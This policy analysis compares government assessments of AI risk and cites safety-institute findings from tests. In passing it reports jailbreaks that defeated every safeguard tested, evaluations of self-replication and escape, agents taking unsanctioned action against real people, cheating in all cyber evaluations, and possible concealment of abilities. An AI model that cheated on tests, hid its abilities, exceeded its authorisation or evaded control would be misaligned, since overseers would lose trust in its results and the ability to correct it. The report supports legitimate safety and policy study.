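- violent or hateful content
- breaches of privacy
- environmental damage
- bias
- unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, including overreliance
- disinformation
- cyberattacks
- infringement of intellectual property
- abusive images
- flaws in components from other suppliers

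The list does not include loss of control. Overreliance comes closest, because it could contribute to passive loss of control, but that entry covers how people interact with a system, not a whole society's loss of control. The original list is in alphabetical order, so weapons coming first does not mean that NIST considered them the most serious risk.

NIST applied the rule loosely in its entry on weapons. The risk qualified even though NIST cited recent research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond an ordinary web search. Attackers would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure, and some of the capabilities in the entry were beyond existing tools. An "evidence base" therefore seems to mean that researchers have run relevant tests, even if the tests found little danger.

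On that reading, it would have been reasonable to include loss of control too. British officials had reported in 2023 that researchers had seen many laboratory examples of AI systems with goals their developers never intended. The most likely reason for the different treatment is that a weapons test gives an organisation information about a model it could already use, while the worst loss-of-control scenarios involved systems that did not yet exist.

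Homeland Security had sounded more worried about weapons a month earlier. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), the department warned that wide access to advanced AI might create new risks by giving attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] attacks". The two statements are compatible, because Homeland Security was describing a possible future and the other agency was reporting test results.

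NIST's rule suits the people who use the guide. A hospital that summarises patient records with a chatbot can check the summaries for errors that might lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, but it can't do anything about a future AI system that resists shutdown. NIST acknowledged that some risks were unknown and that the science of measuring AI was immature, so the 12 risks shouldn't be read as the government's full list of dangers.

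The rule also has a drawback. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, describes a choice between acting early on incomplete information and waiting for evidence while the risks keep changing. It suggests asking whether the evidence will arrive before it is too late to act.

Evidence about frontier AI may go out of date quickly. The length of software task that leading models could finish about half the time grew roughly 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026. At that pace, a guide published a year after researchers collected its evidence would describe models that could handle tasks only about a fifteenth as long as the newest ones could. NIST left room for updates, so its rule only delays the inclusion of a risk. That delay does limited damage when the harm is a false legal citation, but it could be disastrous when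 the harm is irreversible.

### Beside asteroids and supervolcanoes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes over the next 30 years. RAND, which did the assessment for Homeland Security, therefore had to include AI, however limited the evidence was. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) described the six hazards as follows.

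| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear geological evidence, with gaps |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
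| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Over 30 years, these figures imply a chance of about 1 in 500 for a supervolcano eruption and 1 in 330,000 for an impact by an asteroid of that size. Geologists can estimate such risks by counting craters and layers of ash, but this method doesn't work for AI because there have been no AI catastrophes.

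Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each of the six hazards: how it could unfold, what damage it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They gave two main reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, the evidence was too sparse for several of the hazards, and they thought structured surveys of experts would probably be inadequate for risks as new or poorly understood as AI. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would obscure more than it revealed.

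They treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical force of its own and has to act through people, machines or other hazards. In one of their nuclear examples, a leader orders retaliation after an AI system gives a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. For the economy, they pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because its new software was faulty. Neither case requires superhuman AI. But they judged that there was too little evidence to suggest that AI's contribution would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

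They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They called its likelihood over a period such as 100 years unknowable, and saw "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur" in the next 30 years. In their view, stories about how a takeover might turn into a catastrophe were still "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

A year earlier, Britain's Government Office for Science had found too little evidence to *rule out* an existential threat from AI. That statement and RAND's can both be true, because each reports a lack of evidence. The British officials treated the threat as possible until disproved, while the American researchers set it aside until they had a reason to believe in it. Someone who read only one of the two statements could easily misjudge how much the experts knew.

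The dismissal of takeover fits poorly with the rest of the RAND assessment. If the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain, a lack of evidence can't show that it is small, and Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability. They also ask how a loss of control would lead to catastrophe, which can be partly answered from their own definitions. They count four kinds of damage: deaths, harm to ecosystems, instability in society and reduced human capability. Human capability includes people's control over their environment, so a world in which AI systems permanently held power could count as a catastrophe even if nobody had died.

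They were right, though, that reasoning about future systems is weaker evidence than a crater. An assessment that presented the two as equally strong would mislead the officials who had to use it for planning.

They recommended that governments plan for catastrophes when the assessments rest on adequate evidence, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty about the rest. For five of the six hazards, they listed ways to improve response or recovery, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war or developing medicines faster in a pandemic. For AI, they wrote "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain, but they did list preventive options, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist.

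"Not applicable" seems too strong. The AI chapter describes power cuts, financial losses and engineered diseases, and emergency planners know a good deal about responding to all three. Planners don't know which of them AI will cause, so they have reason to prepare for what the three have in common, which is the approach used in the British register for other emergencies.

### When severity is enough

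The State Department commissioned a report, *Defense in Depth*, that reached much more drastic conclusions. It defined catastrophic risks as "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote it for the private firm Gladstone AI over 13 months and consulted more than 200 people, including government officials, security experts and contacts at the leading AI companies.

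They concentrated on the use of AI as a weapon and on loss of control, in which a system might become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They described the timescale and degree of risk as "highly uncertain", but saw that uncertainty as a reason to act. They argued that any plan needed a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes would be extreme and irreversible.

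Under their plan, the executive branch would impose temporary safeguards within one to three years, and Congress would then create an agency with power to license advanced AI. Developers could face criminal and civil liability. Eventually an international agency would monitor compliance, and an agreement among allies would control the supply of advanced chips.

They propose a measure, the "AI breakout timeline", that regulators could use without estimating the chance of extinction. It is the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one, and it would show how much warning governments had. In their example, regulators would aim to keep this at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equal to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A regulator could estimate the figure from the supply of chips, much as arms inspectors estimate how long a country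 would need to build a nuclear weapon.

A regulator would still have to decide whether 18 months of warning was worth the cost, which depends partly on how likely the danger is. Harris and colleagues called their measures proportionate to the size and urgency of the risk, but they could not show this while the degree of risk was highly uncertain. They conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that too much regulation could harm innovation.

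News coverage focused on the most alarming passage. A CNN story that ABC 17 News reprinted quoted Gladstone's warning that, at worst, the most advanced systems might be an "extinction-level threat to the human species". A State Department official told CNN that the department had commissioned the report but that it did not represent the government's views. The report's cover carries the same disclaimer.

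RAND and Gladstone both published reports for federal departments in 2024, and neither claimed to know how likely an existential catastrophe was. RAND's researchers mostly recommended more research, while Gladstone's wanted a licensing system without waiting for more research. This was largely because they disagreed about what a government should do when it doesn't know the risk.

### The threats of the next year

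The American document closest to a ranking of national dangers is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires the intelligence agencies to produce. The March 2026 edition focuses on the "most direct, serious threats" to the country, mainly over the coming year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

The agencies put threats to American territory first, chiefly organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025. Analysts looking one year ahead will naturally rank a continuing toll of that size above a catastrophe that has never happened.

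AI appears later, in a short section on technology that deals mostly with economic and military competition. Analysts describe China as the most capable competitor and say it aims to overtake the United States by 2030. They discuss control briefly, saying that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before anyone deploys them widely. They give no likelihood for a failure of control, though they judge that foreign hackers will "almost certainly" continue their attacks.

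The AI section does not mention extinction. It notes that AI could influence cyber operations and help design weapons. But the section on cyber threats covers ransomware without mentioning AI, and the section on weapons of mass destruction warns that synthetic biology could lead to novel biological threats, also without mentioning AI.

The short horizon only partly explains this, because the U.S. Intelligence Community also looked nine years ahead and considered technology that did not exist. It projects that the number of missiles able to threaten American territory will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption, which it says no country has built.

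A rival state might build the missiles or the quantum computer. The world's leading AI systems come mostly from American companies, and if one of them escaped control, there might be no foreign adversary to watch. Intelligence agencies exist largely to study foreign adversaries, so the omission probably reflects their job more than their view of the risk.

They also left out a well-documented near-term harm. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI featured more prominently in the assessment than in 2024 or 2025, but neither the assessment nor the Senate hearing on it meaningfully discussed the use of AI in disinformation or election interference. At the 2024 hearing, a State Department intelligence official had warned that generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections.

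AI-generated disinformation had spread since then, so a lack of evidence can't explain the change. Defense One links it to the Trump administration and the Republican Party, which had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. Here, a change in political priorities seems to have pushed present harms off the agenda, though critics often worry that a focus on existential risk will do so.

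### Washington in 2026

NIST wrote its guide under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and supported research on controlling AI systems. The administration thus gave less attention to some everyday harms while it kept working on several catastrophic ones.

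In June 2026, an amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have gone further by requiring a federal department to plan how it would work with AI developers and operators of large computing clusters in an acute national security crisis. The department would also have had to look for gaps in its legal powers and develop a way to limit the spread of artificial general intelligence. The amendment was only a proposal, but it included a plan for responding to an AI emergency, which RAND had marked "not applicable" two years earlier.

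As of late 2026, federal assessments have no common rule for how far ahead to look. The intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment, from March, looks mainly one year ahead. Congress asked for a 30-year view in 2022, and NIST's 2024 guide leaves out future systems.

### One list for everyday harm and loss of control

The European Union and China both put everyday harms and loss of control in the same category. The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls this category "systemic risk" and defines it as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' wide reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale.

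This is a much easier test to pass than NIST's, since people can foresee a harm before anyone has measured it. It also sets no minimum number of deaths. Discrimination against millions of job applicants could qualify, as could an engineered pandemic. "Systemic" in European law therefore includes harms that are not catastrophic, and a company that reports a systemic risk may mean something far milder than extinction.

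The European Commission's Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific. Developers that sign this voluntary code agree to always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The list focuses much more on catastrophic risks than the legal definition requires.

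Developers also have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The EU has in effect left companies to make the estimate that British officials declined to make. Companies have better access to their own models than any government does, but they also have a commercial reason to find the risk acceptable. This will work only if regulators have enough expertise to challenge the estimates.

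A national standards committee in China issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework covers familiar problems such as bias, false content, cyberattacks and job disruption, along with people's emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It also covers the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI will escape human control. One of its principles calls for strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival and development.

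Chinese policy already covered loss of control in 2024, when the first version of the framework raised the possibility that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. On this point, the framework is more explicit about a threat to humanity than the AI section of the American threat assessment.

A shared list avoids the false choice between near-term and existential harms, but it doesn't set which to address first. A regulator could accept the whole Chinese list and still spend nearly all its budget on policing online content. To judge how seriously a government takes loss of control, readers also need to know what it spends on the problem and what it requires of developers.

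### Canada, Australia and others

Canadian officials have discussed AI catastrophe in detail without issuing a judgement of their own. In March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a workshop in Ottawa with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 security officials, researchers and people from industry took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, of the think tank, wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), which states that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations.

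They chose five 2030 scenarios for their "ability to illuminate a range of potential and largely neglected risks". Like the British scenarios, these are not a sample of likely futures. In the mildest scenario, AI barely improves, which they consider unlikely. In the next, advanced systems remain mostly controllable, but society becomes dangerously dependent on them.

The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most or all mental work. In one, nobody can control it, which the authors call an existential risk to humanity. In the remaining two, people can control it, but two rival powers might fight an extremely fast and destructive war, or a single power might impose a global tyranny.

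These two cases broaden the British set, where the scenario closest to existential catastrophe depends on an AI system that secretly works against its operators. A permanent tyranny would count as existential under the wider definition, but a government that tested only for disobedient AI would miss that risk.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that no one develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. This is close to the nuclear standard that Stuart Russell described to the House of Lords. They base their recommendation on the speed of progress, the scale of investment and the stated views of credible scientists, but give no probability for any of the five scenarios. As with Gladstone's plan, this argument supports preparation better than it supports a worldwide ban.

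Australia has no national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). It divides responsibility for AI by sector instead, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. Without a national method, Australian researchers had to borrow the British one when they asked 64 experts to rate AI threats.

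This can work well for a faulty diagnostic tool, which has an obvious regulator. But the paper found that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI, where most of the catastrophic scenarios begin. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, wanted to pause new rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators already covered. In a system like this, a risk can go unassessed because no agency is responsible for it, even if nobody has judged it too speculative.

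Like Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland publish national risk analyses that compare dangers by likelihood and impact. In the table below, "not checked" means the document may or may not cover that point.

| Country | Document | Horizon | Loss of control named? | Likelihood given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Generative AI guide, NIST | No fixed period; excludes future systems | No | No |
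| United States | Catastrophic risk assessment for Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues | 30 years | Yes, as AI takeover | No; "deeply uncertain" |
| United States | Report for the State Department, Harris and colleagues | Timescale "highly uncertain" | Yes | Degree of risk "highly uncertain" |
| United States | Annual Threat Assessment, U.S. Intelligence Community | Mainly one year | Only as a need for human control | No |
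| European Union | AI Act and Code of Practice | No fixed period | Yes, in the code | No; developers must estimate it |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| Canada | Workshop report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota | To 2030 | Yes | No |
| Australia | No national risk assessment | – | – | – |
| Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | National risk analyses | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
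| Britain, for comparison | National Risk Register 2026 | Two or five years | Not among the scored risks | Not for AI itself |
| Britain, for comparison | AI Scenarios 2030 | To 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Yes | No |

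## How has new evidence changed official judgements since 2023?

British officials had little test data when they assessed frontier AI in 2023. By December 2026, government scientists had measured many of the abilities that worried those officials, and most had grown quickly. The directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) now believe, with considerable doubt, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. British officials still give no probability for extinction. Their figures for everyday harm are also weaker than the usual contrast between "proven" everyday risks and "speculative" existential ones suggests.

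### Everyday harm is hard to measure too

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) found many documented cases of AI being used for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or serious these harms are.

Official crime figures have the same gap. The Office for National Statistics estimated that people in England and Wales experienced about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than a year earlier. Victims usually can't tell whether a scammer used a language model to write a message, so a survey of victims can't measure how much of the increase AI caused. The National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" cyber incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89, and that total doesn't separate out AI's contribution either.

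The centre does receive reports of attacks in which AI played a part. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that there were more of these in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That would be true of a rise from one a month to seven or from 100 a month to 700. Some of the increase may also reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI during a month of highly publicised outages. At least one attack was serious enough to force the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, The Straits Times reports.

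The International AI Safety Report found no overall fall in employment, but some decline in demand for early-career staff in fields exposed to AI, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The first finding offers limited reassurance, because total employment can barely change even when entry-level hiring falls sharply. Suppose an exposed field employs 3% of all workers and a tenth of them are new entrants. If employers halved their intake, total employment would fall by only 0.15%, which could easily be lost in normal fluctuations, although it would matter a great deal to the graduates affected.

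Officials sometimes know how many people use a technology without knowing how many it harms. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records that more than one in three UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social contact. This figure doesn't measure how many of them were harmed, and some may have benefited.

### What government testers found

The same AISI publication brings together two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. It covers models released up to October 2025.

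| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

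The 60% in the biology row is relative to the experts' score. The experts answered only 38% of these questions correctly, so a model that scored 60% better got about 61% right.

In cyber security, models in 2025 could sometimes complete tasks that require more than ten years of human experience, but they struggled to link many steps into one attack. AISI tests this ability in a "cyber range", a network of computers set up as a target. It tried models on the first three stages of a nine-stage range and found low success rates on the second and third.

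Claude Mythos Preview passed that limit in April 2026, when it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder simulated networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

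The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs were independent, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds on this range more than 78% of the time (0.78¹² is about 0.05). They can be less sure that it would succeed against real companies, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

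In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" before 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance on the probability yardstick. Zero Energy doesn't refute this, because its test had no defenders. But anyone who postponed preparations because of that judgement would have had little time left by December 2026.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish on their own half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In its 2025 results, this length doubled about every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase each year. By February 2026, it was doubling in less than five months, a more than fivefold increase each year. Woollacott reports that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

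### Biology, and how long safeguards last

In 2023, officials left open whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a web search does. AISI has since answered part of that question by asking people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would have been about 54%.

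AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols were feasible, and in its internal studies novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The research that American standards officials cited in 2024 had found minimal help beyond a web search, a finding that no longer holds for writing protocols and carrying out laboratory tasks. A protocol is still far from a weapon, however, and in 2025 models could not reliably design even a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

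Developers try to stop such use by training models to refuse and by monitoring conversations. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, meaning a method that defeats these safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Some safeguards have improved, however. An expert took 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The improvement was concentrated in biology and at certain companies, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to break.

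Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem because users can cheaply remove the safeguards that make them refuse harmful requests. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the 2026 gap holds, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will arrive roughly half a year after it. Safeguards on the best closed models therefore mainly give defenders time to fix their systems.

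### Capability and disposition

Officials wrote in 2023 that an AI system would need both the capability and the disposition to escape human control. AISI tests for the capability with tasks that an escaping system might have to complete, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying time on a cloud computer. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them.

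To escape, a system would have to complete the whole sequence unnoticed, so a success rate above 60% on these tasks doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. If escape took four independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The tests are also simpler than the real actions, which suggests an even lower figure. But a system that could make many attempts would not need a high chance of success on each.

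The evidence on what models are disposed to do changed more abruptly. As of October 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen a model try to replicate itself or deliberately do badly in a test without being prompted to. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

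These findings do not show that any system was seeking power, since an agent may break a rule simply because that is the quickest way to finish its task. But officials can no longer assume that models misbehave only when asked to. The findings also make test scores harder to trust, because a model could score too high by cheating or too low by hiding its abilities.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves faster than evidence about its effects arrives. Ministers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come only after serious harm, or too late for any measure to work.

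Faster progress makes waiting riskier. If testing a new safety method takes six months and the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, that length grows by a factor of 1.7 during the test. If it doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 2.3. The testers would have good evidence of how the method works on models that developers had already replaced.

The dilemma is more severe for some decisions than for others. Parliament can repeal a reporting rule that proves pointless, and a bank can refund a customer who loses money while ministers wait for better fraud data. Decisions are hard when the harm would be irreversible and the measure to prevent it would be very expensive, such as stopping the development of larger models because of a possible loss of control.

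Experts disagree most about loss of control. In the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues described three positions, which were that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is modestly likely but severe enough to warrant attention. The 2026 edition, published in February before the summer's incidents, again reported wide disagreement. According to the report, existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

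The three positions combine a disagreement about how likely catastrophe is with one about how much risk a society should accept. Two people who both put the chance at 1% could end up in different camps, one calling it implausible and the other calling it a reason to prepare. Test results won't settle the disagreement about acceptable risk, but they can settle some of the disagreement about likelihood. Experts who expected AI to remain poor at long, complicated tasks have had to reconsider, though tests on today's models provide much less evidence about the behaviour of far more capable systems.

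### Ministers move towards legislation

In December 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said AISI's findings would inform policy. The government preferred regulators who respond flexibly to how people use AI over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Ministers had taken a similar position in 2024, when they declined to rush into legislation.

By September 2026 the official tone had changed, but more on cyberattacks than on extinction. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Ahmed (2026) asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said that governments had to take such worries seriously and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was "much more focused on risks today", chiefly cyber risk. He was also concerned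 about biochemical risk and about models that go beyond their instructions. He said that turning these into an existential question required logical steps that were "quite significant and severe".

Two weeks later, on 12 October, the government announced a set of measures, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan now promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers said they would:

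- explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control
- work out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for
- look at how organisations could identify and report near misses
- use frontier AI more widely to defend government systems, after two pilots that helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities

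Only the last of these extended something that already worked. The rest were plans to examine options, and the government had not yet written loss of control into law. Narayan appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he left them to decide what "adequately" meant.

The choice of bill meant that ministers could act on loss of control without first deciding whether it might lead to extinction, because an AI system that disables a hospital is a cyber emergency in either case. However, duties on hospitals and utilities protect the possible victims and would not by themselves make a developer keep control of its system.

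The work on AI agents begins to fill a gap in the national risk register, whose July edition had no loss-of-control scenario. Near-miss reporting could also ease the evidence dilemma. If, to use an invented ratio, 300 agents break out of their test environments for every one that causes serious damage, regulators who count breakouts will notice a rising trend long before those who count only cases of serious damage.

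### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors gave a more general warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Downing Street published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee.

They were concerned about companies that use AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the process. AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people set priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. Full automation of the research is often called recursive self-improvement. It could bring dangerous cyber and biological abilities sooner and leave less time to test safety measures. Each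 generation of AI would also have more influence over the next. The *Technical primer* stresses that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that full automation of AI research "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

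On safety, the directors wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI has broken every safeguard it has tested, which supports the first claim, at least for safeguards against misuse. The second is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, so it could only rest on the absence of evidence.

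They concluded overall that, "on the current course", AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and that serious harm might follow. They said they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

This judgement is incomplete by the standards for British intelligence analysts. It uses "could", which isn't on the probability yardstick, and gives "on the current course" instead of a date. It is still more informative than the statement from 2023, when the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, because later events could count against it. If developers found ways to oversee much more capable systems, for example, the directors' worry would turn out to have been misplaced.

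The two statements also concern different outcomes. The earlier one was about human extinction or the collapse of society, while the conclusion Burnham quoted was about control. Narayan's doubts about extinction are therefore compatible with the directors' warning, and the letter is not evidence that AISI now considers extinction likely.

Some of the apparent change since 2023 is also a change in emphasis. In 2023, officials reported that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely. In 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that many experts took the possibility of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control seriously. The same expert could hold both views, because a very unlikely catastrophe can still deserve serious attention. The test results and the growing share of research done by AI are better evidence of a real change than the difference between these two accounts of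 expert opinion.

### A G20 agreement

Burnham used stronger language than his advisers. He read out their caveat, but added that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that nations should agree on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. He also said it was "not all doom".

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham wants the group to agree on an AI compact that year. His principles include human control, transparency, independent verification of how companies develop AI, and wider benefits. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to OpenAI's.

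The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold in the year before the summit.

Winning American support is the larger difficulty, because most of the leading developers are American. President Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax and worries that limits on American laboratories would help China. According to Ahmed, the White House has reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Independent verification might still appeal to governments that distrust each other, because each could check what the others' developers were doing. But without the United States, an agreement would not cover most of the systems that worry AISI.

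### Serious but not imminent

A few days after the letter, officials described a different AI risk in more precise terms. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that Burnham's office agreed with an assessment by the US National Security Agency. The agency judged that recent breakthroughs by leading AI companies might pose a serious risk to encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages, but that the risk was neither imminent nor pervasive. Anthropic had also presented a method that raised doubts about how long one type of data protection would stay reliable, though the company and security experts expected no immediate effect.

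Officials had judged separately, within one sentence, how bad the problem was, how soon it would arrive and how widespread it was. A reader could take it seriously without panicking. Burnham's spokesperson told the public to keep their devices up to date and said that banks and the makers of phones and browsers would handle the rest.

Organisations have good reason to start early even if the danger is years away. Cryptographers use a simple rule, usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca. Replacing encryption is already urgent if

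years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until someone can break the code

An attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them once someone breaks the encryption. A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems therefore has records at risk if anyone can break its current encryption within 25 years.

Part of this reasoning applies to loss of control. Governments should still begin preparing when preparation would take longer than the time remaining, even though there are no stored secrets to protect. They can't yet compare the two, because experts disagree about how much time remains and nobody knows how long it will take to develop reliable control methods. Encryption is also an easier problem because engineers already have newer standards to switch to. For more capable AI, de Zoete and Burnikell saw no reliable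 evidence that a solution exists, so research has to come first.

### Has cyber risk joined the two categories?

The ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software now matters to both near-term harms and existential risk. A criminal can use it to steal customer records, and a hostile state can use it to shut down a power grid. An AI system trying to escape human control would need much the same skill to break into other computers and stay there. So when GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about $50, the result was relevant to all three risks.

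These risks also overlap in time. The National Cyber Security Centre has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reports. Officials use the same two-year period to score malicious attacks in the national risk register. A possible catastrophe from AI has thus become a near-term concern by the government's own measure, which makes it difficult to assume that near-term harms are minor.

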